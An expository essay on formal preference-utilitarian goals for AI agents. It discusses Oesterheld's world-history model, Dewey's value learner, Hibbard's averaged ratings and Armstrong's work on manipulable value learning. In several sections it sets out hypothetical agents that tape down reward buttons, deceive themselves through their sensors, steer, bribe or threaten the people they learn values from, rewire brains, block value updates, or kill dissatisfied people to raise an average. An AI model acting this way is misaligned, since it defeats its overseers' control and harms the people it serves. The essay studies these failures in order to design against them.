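# Preference utilitarianism over world histories as a formal goal for AI agents

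## Preferences, utility functions and world histories

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone concerned, taken together. Like other forms of utilitarianism, it judges what is right by total welfare, but it differs in defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Its best-known defenders, the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, stated it in ordinary prose. Economists and computer scientists have tried to state it exactly, as a function that should determine which of any two histories is better by everyone's preferences. A history is a complete course of events from the first moment to the last.

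In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) wants a formal version of preference utilitarianism because scientists and engineers solve well-specified tasks, and "make the world better" is not yet well specified.

### What satisfies a preference

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines preference utilitarianism as the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. In the technical sense used here, a person's preference that p is satisfied if and only if p is true, whether or not she finds out or feels anything. If a woman wants her brother to be safe and he is safe, her preference is satisfied, even if she dies believing that he drowned.

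Hedonism, the older rival theory, was held by Jeremy Bentham and defines well-being as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the brother's safety does not benefit his sister until she learns of it. The usual test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was plugged in. A simple hedonist would not object to using it. But if she wants to write a great novel, the machine does not satisfy that preference, because she has written nothing.

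Economists came to rely on preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. The economist John Harsanyi turned this reliance on preferences into a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants.

The truth-based definition has a large advantage for formalization. A complete history determines whether any proposition p about the course of events is true, so once the content of a preference is known, we can tell from the history whether it is satisfied, without measuring anyone's feelings.

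The definition also has a problem. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) discusses Derek Parfit's case of someone who meets a sick stranger, strongly wants him to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger recovers. On the unrestricted theory, this makes the well-wisher's own life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Counting only desires for things that require the person's own existence would avoid this result, but then a devoted fan would gain nothing when her team wins. Counting only what enters the person's awareness would also avoid it, but then a secret affair would do no harm to the betrayed spouse. Some philosophers accept the result. The formal proposals mostly do the same without comment, since a function of the whole history can respond to anything in it. The stranger's recovery then counts toward the total through his own preferences and again through those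 of everyone who wished him well.

### From rankings to numbers

A preference is a comparison, such as liking the mountains more than the sea. Different people's comparisons cannot simply be added up, so the formal proposals replace each person's comparisons with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that person prefers.

If utilities record only a ranking of outcomes, they don't contain enough information for arithmetic such as averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of outcomes, one with utilities 2 and 4, the other with utilities 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four outcomes, but it raises the second average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

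We can use lotteries to place a person's preferences on a numerical scale. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. Suppose that someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

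John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when this succeeds for all of a person's preferences at once. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
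- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, whatever the rest of the lottery holds.

Her preferences meet all four if and only if some function $u$ exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, $\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$.

Real people often violate these conditions. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. She can have 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the 2,500. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options,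 so by independence they should not affect which option a person prefers. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires $0.34\,u(2400)$ to be greater than $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$ and the second requires it to be smaller. Anyone who assigns such a person a utility function must therefore revise some of her preferences to make them consistent.

The theorem does not pick out a single utility function, even for someone perfectly consistent. If $u$ fits her preferences, so does $a\,u + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. For example, assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff represents the same traveller's preferences as before. While she chooses alone, the choice of function matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It becomes a serious problem when we add her utilities to someone else's.

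The choice of scale $a$ can change which option has the highest total utility. Suppose Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants one by the sea (the couple is Zinke's, but the numbers are only an illustration). If Ann assigns 1 to the mountains and 0 to the sea, and Ben assigns 0 and 0.8, the mountains have the higher total utility, 1 to 0.8. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but it gives the sea the higher total, 1.6 to 1. Oesterheld makes the same point about $u$ and $2u$, and says that utility functions make the problem of comparing people explicit without solving it. Two people can even share every preference, including preferences over lotteries, while one finds that the options range from torture to bliss and the other finds them all rather poor, so their preferences alone can't distinguish them.

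The constant $b$, which sets the zero level, doesn't affect the comparison between two histories if the same people exist in both, because it adds the same amount to each total. But if one history contains an extra person whose utility there is 1, he raises its total. Subtracting 2 from his whole utility function leaves his preferences unchanged, yet he now lowers the total. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, therefore gives the zero an ethical meaning, as the threshold above which it is desirable to add a person to the population. Setting that threshold requires a moral judgement, because preferences over lotteries don't determine it.

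### Why the function scores whole histories

In Oesterheld's formal model, a history is a function $h$ from time steps to world states. $h(0)$ is the state of the entire world at the start, $h(1)$ is the state one step later, and so on without end. A utility function takes all of $h$ as input. Some preferences cannot be expressed by scoring the state of the world at a single moment, or by scoring each moment and adding up the results.

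Some preferences are about the past. In an example from Zinke, someone might want the last dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday. Two histories can lead to the same present state even if the dinosaur died on a Tuesday in one and on a Wednesday in the other, so a utility function that scores only the present state must give them the same score.

A person may also care about the order of events, preferring a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to David Velleman. If the two lives consist of the same moments in reverse order, adding up scores for the moments gives both lives the same total.

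People also have preferences about events after their death, such as what happens to their remains. Heathwood doubts that those who follow a dead person's instructions do so for that person's benefit. Still, whether such a preference is satisfied depends on events after its holder's death, and any function that scored only her lifetime would leave those events out.

Scoring whole histories also takes a side in an older dispute. A desire theorist can value a life by adding up all the satisfied and frustrated desires within it, or by asking which life the person most wants to lead. These methods give different answers in Parfit's addiction case. Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an intense desire for more of it, and promises an endless free supply. The life with the drug contains far more satisfied desires, but hardly anyone wants it. A utility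 function over histories represents this preference directly by assigning a higher number to the history without the drug.

A utility function over world histories requires people to have very extensive preferences. Heathwood points out that some people, and presumably all animals, have no desires about their lives as a whole. Ranking complete histories of the world is more demanding still, and surely nobody already has such a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether rationality requires anyone even to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The common reply, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that it need only be possible to extend a person's preferences to a complete ranking without contradiction. This requirement is easier to accept, but incomplete preferences can usually be extended in more than one way, and the person's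 own preferences don't determine which extension to use.

An AI agent has no direct access to world histories. It has an interaction history, the sequence of its own actions and observations, and many different world histories are compatible with any one such sequence. Much formal work on artificial agents nevertheless defines utility on the interaction history, because that is what the agent can compute with. The abstract of Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* names the trouble this causes as self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends on what its camera shows can do as well by putting a picture in front of the lens as by changing the scene. The parallel with the experience machine is close: the observations are right and p is false. Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions, and then computes utility from the model.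 With a function $W$ that scores world histories, the quantity for the agent to maximise becomes an expectation,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid x)\,W(h),$$

where $x$ is the interaction history so far, including the action under consideration, and $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability that the world history is $h$ given $x$. The goal is now about the world, though the agent still gets its evidence about the world through the camera.

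### The weighted sum and its four blanks

The plainest form of the global welfare function, the function that scores a history by combining the utilities of everyone who counts, is

$$W(h) = \sum_n w_n\,u_n(h).$$

Here $n$ runs over individuals, $u_n$ is the utility function of individual $n$, and $w_n$ is a weight. Harsanyi proved that a sum of this kind follows from conditions on rational preference. Oesterheld keeps the sum but takes it over every physical structure at every time step, and infers the utilities by Bayes' theorem.

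The formula adds utilities across people, but each person's $u_n$ need not be additive, so it can represent a preference for lives that get better over time or for poetic justice. This flexibility does not accommodate the view that an equal distribution is better in itself, whatever anyone prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism describes theorists who rank complete worlds directly instead of adding. They avoid the problem of scale, but they must explain in some other way how everyone's preferences determine the ranking.

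As it stands the formula is a template with four blanks.

Hammond asks whether a social choice rule should include foreigners, animals and unborn generations. In economics the modeller lists the agents, but a purely physical description of the world contains only arrangements of matter, so somebody has to say which arrangements count as individuals.

Preference utilitarianism has to specify which preferences each person's utility function represents. People sometimes want things because of false beliefs, as in Heathwood's example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie that will make her ill. The function could represent a person's actual preferences, those she would have with full information, or those her choices reveal. Hammond instead defines an individual's welfare as whatever decisions affecting only that individual ought to maximise. Whether and how much her desires matter is then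 an ethical question. His formula is still a sum, so the additive form alone does not make a theory preference utilitarian.

Doubling the weight $w_n$ has the same effect as doubling the utility function $u_n$, so "equal weights" means nothing until some rule puts the utility functions on a common scale. With equal weights, the choice of that rule determines how much each individual's preferences count.

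**When preferences are read.** Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. It seems right to let him stay on the ground, but the answer is less clear if he will regret that for decades. Parfit's drug example is also relevant, since a sum that uses each morning's preferences counts the addict's desire for the drug every morning. And if an agent can influence what people will want later, using their later preferences lets it raise $W$ by changing what they want instead of changing the world to suit them.

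### Specification and decision procedure

A value specification is a statement of an AI agent's goal that is precise enough to determine, in principle, which of any two histories the agent should prefer. $W$ would be a value specification if all four of its blanks were filled in. Oesterheld suggests that formalisations like his could in theory serve as value specifications, but concedes that his own is incomputable and would also need complete information about the world, down to individual particles.

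Critics of utilitarianism have long raised a similar complaint, that nobody can calculate all the consequences of each act for every person for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. An investor's criterion, for example, is total return, but the best procedure for getting it may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. Most utilitarians offer their principle as a criterion of rightness, and Oesterheld likewise does not intend his formula as a decision procedure for humans.

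The distinction answers the objection that $W$ is useless because nobody can compute it, but it helps less when $W$ is an agent's goal. Utilitarians usually advise people to rely on ordinary moral rules when they cannot calculate, and those rules come from outside the theory. An agent built only to maximise $W$ must use a computable estimate of it, and has nothing else to consult when the estimate is wrong.

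## Agents that maximise an average of utility functions

Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard each designed an AI agent that maximises an average of several utility functions. Dewey averages over competing guesses about what the agent's designers want, while Hibbard averages over the utility functions of different people. The two averages can have the same formula, and even the same numbers, but require different behaviour.

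### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011) sought an alternative to reinforcement learning in *Learning What to Value*. A reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward at each time step and aims to maximise the expected total. Dewey objects that this is the only goal reinforcement learning can give an agent in the real world, and that it doesn't match any human goal. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot presses a reward button whenever a room is clean. The robot can get the button pressed by cleaning, but it can also tape the button down, which works even if the house is dirty. If the owner is more careful about when she presses the button, the robot's goal is still to have it pressed.

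Dewey replaces the reward with a probability distribution over candidate utility functions. Let $y$ be a complete interaction history, from the agent's first action to its last observation. The value learner gives it the score

$$V(y) = \sum_U P(U \mid y)\,U(y),$$

where $P(U \mid y)$ is the probability that the candidate $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in $y$. It then chooses the action with the highest expected score, $\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,V(y)$, where $x$ is again the interaction history so far, including the action under consideration. The designers don't have to know the right utility function. They do have to specify what counts as evidence about it, since that is the job of $P(U \mid y)$.

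The probabilities depend on the whole of $y$, including things the agent hasn't observed yet. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is either at home or at work, and the drone can find out which at a small loss of utility. If it judges this plan by its present half-and-half mixture of "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the office", finding out seems wasteful, because both destinations score equally under that mixture. The drone sees the benefit only if it judges each possible future by the utility function it will have in that future.

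In one sense, a value learner's utility function is fixed from the start, even though the agent appears to change it as it learns. As the forum post points out, $P(U \mid y)$ and $U(y)$ both depend only on $y$, so $V$ is itself an ordinary utility function over interaction histories. The learning rule $P(U \mid y)$ is part of $V$, so if the designers choose a bad rule, the agent will pursue its consequences as firmly as any other agent pursues its goal.

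### One person's unknown wishes, or two people's known ones

Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, and two utility functions to consider.

| Option | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be equally likely guesses about what Ann wants. If the agent has to act at once, it should choose C, which has an expected utility of 0.6. Now suppose it can ask Ann first, but asking lowers utility by 0.05. It then chooses A if her answer points to $U_1$ and B if it points to $U_2$. Either way, the chosen option scores 1 on her actual utility function, so asking first gives an expected utility of 0.95. The agent should ask whenever doing so lowers utility by less than 0.4.

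Now let $U_1$ be Ann's utility function and $U_2$ be Ben's, both fully known and equally weighted. The averages in the table are the same as before, but the agent has nothing to learn from Ann or Ben. Asking would only reduce the average utility by 0.05, to 0.55, so the agent should choose C straight away.

In Dewey's formula, Ann's answer changes $P(U_1 \mid y)$ from one half to 1 or 0. If the halves are instead the weights given to two people, no observation should change them. An agent that treats Ann and Ben as two guesses about a single person will ask one of them and then satisfy only that person's preferences. If it treats two guesses about Ann as two people, it will give her a compromise between what she wants and something she doesn't care about.

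Any agent that serves many people and doesn't know them perfectly has to deal with both cases at once. It needs something like

$$\sum_n w_n \sum_U P(U_n = U \mid y)\,U(y),$$

where the inner sum averages over guesses about person $n$ and the outer sum adds up the people. Evidence should shift the inner probabilities and leave the weights $w_n$ alone.

The value of asking is an instance of a result from 1967, when the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for values. Under quite general conditions, an agent can expect to do strictly better if it refines its own values before acting.

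They also qualify the claim that asking two people achieves nothing. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first the two think any division gives one what it takes from the other. After some reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covered several options, and one of them is better for both. In the table, their conversation would add a row D that beats C for both people. So asking Ann and Ben is pointless only if the agent already knows all the options in as much detail as they care about. Their answers can improve the options, but can't settle which one is "right".

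### Steering the evidence

Asking Ann is worth 0.95 only because the agent can't choose her answer. If it could, it might prefer whichever answer makes its work easier. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives this problem its name. The agent manipulates the process by which it is supposed to learn its values. It could choose whom to ask, wait until Ann is tired, or ask her a leading question. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten her, or take over the communication channel and write the answers itself.

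Armstrong's main example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 on the cake function, and each death is worth 1 on the death function. It can also ask its programmer which function is right, and it will believe the answer.

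In the naive version of the problem, the agent, like the drone, mistakenly judges its future actions by its present mixed values, which make one cake worth 0.5 and three deaths worth 1.5. If it asks, it will do one or the other with equal probability, for an average of 1. It therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths for 1.5. Under Dewey's rule, which judges each future by the probabilities that hold in that future, the agent asks, because asking is worth 1 in the half of cases where the answer is cake and 3 in the other half, for an average of 2.

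But suppose the agent has already worked out that its programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So even an agent that correctly judges outcomes by its future values will choose not to ask. If the options were three cakes or one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure of hearing "cake". Both problems arise because the agent knows how the evidence will change its values but hasn't changed them yet.

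Ordinary beliefs don't work like this. If you know that tomorrow's test will convince you that it is going to rain, you should be convinced today. More exactly, a Bayesian's present probability for a claim always equals the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to arrive at each. Armstrong asks for the same property in values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate $U$ and every action $a$,

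$$E\big[P(U \mid y) \mid a\big] = P(U).$$

The agent may expect its values to change a lot, for example from one half to 0 or 1, without expecting any of its own actions to push them in a particular direction.

Armstrong then shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It will find that out before it acts. With its values evenly divided, it expects to make three of the easy thing, for 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. If it listens, it will end up making one of the hard thing, for 1. So it refuses to listen. Yet the situation is perfectly symmetrical between cake and death, so the expected probability of each stays at one half and the agent satisfies the condition. The remedy is to require the same equality given any fact $F$:

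$$E\big[P(U \mid y) \mid F, a\big] = P(U \mid F).$$

If the agent knows it would learn that the easy option is wrong, it must already consider that option wrong, so it gains nothing by not listening.

With colleagues, Armstrong later found a more intuitive way to put the requirement. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right utility function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but can't affect it. In the notation used here,

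$$P(U \mid y) = \sum_\mu P(U \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid y),$$

where $\mu$ is an environment, a complete specification of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent learns about $\mu$ as it would learn about any other fact. This is the condition that removes the incentive to steer.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favour, asking either parent reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, choosing whom to ask is choosing the career. In the example, the child scores 10 on the banker function and 1 on the doctor function whichever parent it asks, so it asks the mother.

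Armstrong and colleagues also show that an agent with such a learning process may accept a loss on every function it is learning about. We can illustrate this by adding a penalty to their example. Suppose reaching the mother lowers the child's score by 2 on both functions, while reaching the father carries no penalty. If the child reaches the mother, it scores 8 instead of 10 on the banker function and −1 instead of 1 on the doctor function. It still chooses the mother, because it will then have the banker function and score 8 on it, whereas with the father it would have the doctor function and score 1.

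They use the term "unriggability" for the weaker condition that no policy shifts the expected outcome of the learning. Their chess example shows how little this condition guarantees. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its utility function rewards a win for the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the utility functions but not the sides. Each utility function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong's condition with facts would rule this out, since if the toss makes the agent play white, the swap changes the probability of the function that rewards a win for white from 1 to 0.

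Armstrong admitted in 2015 that he didn't know how to design an agent that meets the condition, and suspected that the version with facts might be too strong to be useful. He offered a rougher alternative in which the agent switches from one utility function to another when it receives a signal, and a correction term exactly offsets the utility it expects to lose or gain by switching. Such an agent has no reason to block or trigger the signal. However, it also has no reason to learn, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

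*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test for any design of this kind, which is to ask whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. It may well if the agent takes its values from whatever people tell it later. With an uninfluenceable process it would not, provided the designers have tied the right utility function to a fact that the button can't alter, such as what people wanted before anyone pressed it. Hibbard arrived at much the same solution while working on an agent that serves many people.

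### Hibbard's average over modelled people

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that AI systems should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and take it as their reward. He later conceded that such a system might alter people to make them look happier. His 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* sets out a replacement, which chapter 7 of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) develops equation by equation.

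Hibbard starts from the observation that people can't write down their own values accurately. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of them happily explained why they had picked it. Hibbard compares specifying values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real text had beaten programs built on linguists' rules. He therefore wants to learn values statistically. But this needs a powerful learner, and a powerful AI system is unsafe until it has the right values.

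His way out is to divide the work between two agents. The first only builds a model of the world. From a set of candidate programs $q$ it selects the one that maximises

$$P(\text{record} \mid q)\,\varphi(q),$$

where the record is the interaction history collected so far and $\varphi$ gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. It makes no predictions and takes no actions except to report its result. Hibbard proves that it will report honestly. The proof is short: the quantity it maximises depends only on a record that is already complete, so no report can increase it.

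Learning a good model of the world requires a record that includes an agent's actions, but the first agent doesn't act. Hibbard uses many surrogate agents to supply those actions, each talking to only one person so that none can form a model of society as a whole. This part of the plan needs more argument. The 2012 paper simply describes the surrogates as "safe, human-level" AI agents, so the designers must have solved a smaller version of the problem before they begin.

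The second agent acts in the world and takes its goal from the model. The designers give it a list $D$ of the people alive at the time. In the first version of the goal (equation 7.7 in the book), the agent runs the model forward to some possible future and asks the modelled person $d$ to rate her recent experience there from 0 to 1. The model is partly random, so it yields many possible answers, and the agent averages them:

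$$u_d(h) = \frac{\sum_k P_k\, r_k}{\sum_k P_k}.$$

Here $h$ is the modelled world history, $k$ runs over the possible conversations that end in a rating within a time limit, $P_k$ is the probability of a conversation and $r_k$ is the rating. If a person has a 70 per cent chance of answering 0.8, a 20 per cent chance of answering 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of not answering in time, their utility is 0.66 divided by 0.9, or about 0.73. For a small child, the agent asks the model of a parent or guardian.

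To use this method, the designers only need to be able to talk to the model, and no one has to understand how it represents a human mind. Because the agent questions the model rather than the woman, it can ask about an enormous number of futures that she would never think of when writing down her values.

Equation 7.8 then takes the average over everyone on the list:

$$W(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(h).$$

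This is the previous section's weighted sum with equal weights, and the limits of 0 and 1 serve as Hibbard's normalisation. He averages to balance different people's interests and to filter out noise, since individuals value things inconsistently and their inconsistencies tend to cancel out in a large group. Filtering out noise treats people's ratings as imperfect measurements, which is closer to Dewey's kind of average. A large sample reduces random error in the average, but the agent can't tell from the average whether a particular low rating was a slip or a sincere objection from someone whose life the plan would ruin, because the average is the same in both cases.

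### Whose judgement, at what time

Equation 7.8 takes its ratings from the people who live in the future under consideration, so the agent can raise $W$ by changing what people want, a weakness mentioned in the previous section. For example, it could operate on their brains so that they rate everything at 1. Hibbard illustrates this with a drawing of an AI system that performs brain surgery on a person to secure its reward.

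His remedy is to have the future rated by people as they are now. Suppose a machine could rewire Ann to be content. Ann as she is today would rate that future 0.1, and the rewired Ann would rate it 1. The revised equations use the 0.1 instead of the 1 used in Equation 7.8, so the machine no longer gains by rewiring her.

To obtain the 0.1, the agent runs two copies of the model (equation 7.9). One contains Ann in the present, and the other contains the future she will judge. The agent connects them so that the modelled Ann can explore the future world by sight and hearing before rating it. Equation 7.10 averages over what the agent doesn't know about her present state, and equation 7.11 averages over people. Equation 7.12 averages over the world histories compatible with a given interaction history, and equation 7.13 sets the time of judgement to the present.

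This revision changes both the question and the person who answers it. In equation 7.7 a person rates her own recent experience, so the woman from the previous section who believes her brother has drowned, when he is in fact safe, would give a low rating. In equation 7.9 a person inspects the world from outside and may notice that the brother is alive. This moves from hedonism towards the satisfaction of preferences, but only partly, because the person sees a short interval at the end of the modelled history rather than all of it, and the agent adds up such ratings over time. The ratings could easily miss a preference about the course of a whole life, such as wanting it to improve.

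The way the equations treat uncertainty about present values also gives the agent no reason to seek information about them. The agent isn't sure what Ann wants now, so it averages over the possibilities, with probabilities based on the interaction history up to the present. Nothing she might say later enters the calculation. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ in the table are equally likely guesses about her, the agent chooses C for 0.6 without asking her, like the drone that judged by its present mixture. It will still use an answer that happens to reach it, because it relearns the model from time to time. Armstrong and colleagues' condition suggests a repair, in which the agent could keep Ann's present preferences as the standard but let later evidence count towards what those preferences are.

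Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, argues that his design anticipated the principles in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, one of which is that the machine is initially uncertain about human preferences. He points out that his agent has no information about preferences until it has learned its model. This is true of the first stage, but by the time the second stage begins to act, the agent uses only the single most probable model and no longer accounts for uncertainty about whether that model is right.

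Hibbard doesn't want an agent to follow today's values forever, and asks whether we would want our own world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step. This brings back the naive form of Armstrong's problem. The agent judges the future by its present values, but its later self will act on different ones, so it has a motive to prevent the update, or to prevent people from changing their minds. Hibbard recognises the conflict and cites Armstrong on it, although he prefers to call it an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. His solution in chapter 7 is to write the updates into the agent's definition, so that they take place whether or not they maximise anything. This determines what the program does when an update is due, but it doesn't remove the motive. In the next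 chapter, Hibbard turns to an agent that models itself, which he considers a better and more general approach.

The list $D$ is also fixed at the present, so the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. Hibbard suggests that the existing members could decide by consensus who joins it later.

### The worst-off and the dead

An average can be high while some people do very badly. Hibbard considers the alternative associated with John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should be of greatest benefit to the least well-off. Equation 7.14 replaces the average with the lowest rating anyone gives:

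$$W(h) = \min_{d \in D} u_d(h).$$

He rejects this for political and technical reasons. Politically, the agent would help only the least contented person, whereas even the most progressive societies do something for everybody else. Technically, if a single inconsolable person rates every possible future at 0, the minimum is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no basis for choosing between a good world and a terrible one.

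Equation 7.15 is a compromise:

$$W(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d(h)\big),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function that flattens out as ratings rise. Hibbard leaves the choice of $f$ open. One that meets his conditions is $f(u) = (3u - u^2)/2$. With this function, raising someone from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, and raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065.

Suppose two people rate one future at 0.9 and 0.2, and both rate another at 0.5. The plain average is higher for the unequal future, 0.55 to 0.5. If $f$ is applied to each rating before averaging, the equal future scores higher, 0.625 to about 0.61. Hibbard compares the effect to progressive taxation. A more sharply curved $f$ would protect the worst-off more, but the theory gives no way to choose the curvature. Using $f$ can also make the agent reject a gamble that everyone prefers. In 2019 Hibbard called $f$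 "a hack" and added that there seemed to be no good theoretical answers for human utility values.

The agent also needs a rule for people who die. If it dropped them from the average, it could raise the average by killing dissatisfied people. For example, ignoring $f$, three people with ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an average of about 0.67. If the third person dies and is dropped, the average rises to 0.9. Hibbard instead keeps the dead in the average with a utility of 0, so it falls to 0.6. No value for the dead works well under the minimum rule. A low value would permanently set the minimum, and a higher one would reward the agent for the death of whoever was worst off. This is another reason he prefers equation 7.15.

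As he writes it, the rule applies to anyone who is dead at the time of judgement, not to anyone who is dead in the future being judged. If the judgement is made now, a living person therefore rates the futures in which she has died, and she may give a decent score to one in which her children do well. After her death, her utility is 0 in every history, so her wishes about what happens after she is gone no longer affect any choice.

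### What Hibbard concedes

In his preface, Hibbard calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and says that it doesn't match his own somewhat libertarian political instincts. He accepts it because a libertarian approach would lead to competition between powerful AI systems, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

The intrusiveness comes from the first stage, which has to observe people closely enough to predict how each would rate a future. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine an agent based on human values that wouldn't do this. He hopes for openness about how the system works, and for a contract under which people agree to be modelled in return for having their values count. He doesn't say what happens to those who refuse. If they stay out of the model, their ratings are missing from the average, and the agent's objective gives no direct weight to what it does to them.

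Hibbard compares the agent's choices to votes in a democracy, except that the agent predicts the consequences and the modelled citizens only judge them. A person who gives every future the same rating, high or low, has no influence on the outcome. Like a democracy, the design could allow a tyranny of the majority, and Hibbard notes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery persisted for decades under the United States constitution. His design has no rights or constitutional limits, so the protection of minorities depends on the curve the designers choose for $f$. If a large majority would rate a future slightly higher because it harms a small group, a moderate $f$ may not stop the agent from choosing it. Hibbard answers that the general population is arguably more trustworthy than a set of ambiguous rules and the few people who interpret them.

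Hibbard says that this universe doesn't have enough resources to compute his agent's equations exactly, and suggests randomly sampling histories and dividing the model into modules. The task is finite in principle. For the first stage, a program that simply lists the record of human society has some length $n$. The 2012 paper proves that no program longer than $n$ can score better, so a search through all programs up to that length would find the best one. But the number of such programs grows exponentially with $n$, which is very large for a record of human society.

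Approximation can also create incentives that the exact equations exclude. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead because it can't compute any further. A commenter's exchange with the author compares it to a man who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after they end. In two years he will care about the three years after that, and will spend his time worrying about the debt. His best plan today is to take the loan and make sure his later self doesn't worry about it. An agent that plans this way likewise has reason to tamper with its own future judgement.

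## Reading preferences off the physical world

Hibbard's agent starts from a list of living people that its designers supply. Oesterheld wanted to avoid needing such a list, so his 2016 formalisation in *Synthese* starts from a complete physical description of a world, with nothing marking where the people are. From that description he infers which parts of the world have preferences and what those preferences are, then adds them up.

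### Given agents and embedded agents

Oesterheld objects to a model that game theory shares with much of economics and AI. In this model, an agent stands outside its environment, receives observations from it and sends actions back. The model specifies the agent's utility function in advance. In Harsanyi's utilitarianism, for example, the modeller writes down the agents and their utility functions, and the theory starts by adding up their utilities. Oesterheld calls such models dualist because they treat minds as separate from matter. In these models, nothing that happens in the environment can interfere with an agent's reasoning or change what it wants.

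The dualist model suits chess, where the players are not on the board and losing a bishop doesn't change anyone's wish to win. But real people are part of the physical world. A brain obeys the same physical laws as the room around it, and a stroke or a drug can change what its owner wants. A physical description of the world therefore raises two questions that the dualist model leaves to the modeller: which objects are agents, and what is the utility function of an object?

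One way to answer the first question is to set a test, such as being alive, being a person or being conscious. Most preference utilitarians count only humans, or sort beings into a few classes of moral standing, as Singer does. But Oesterheld thinks such yes-or-no tests are very hard to define for arbitrary arrangements of matter, so he applies a single procedure to everything instead.

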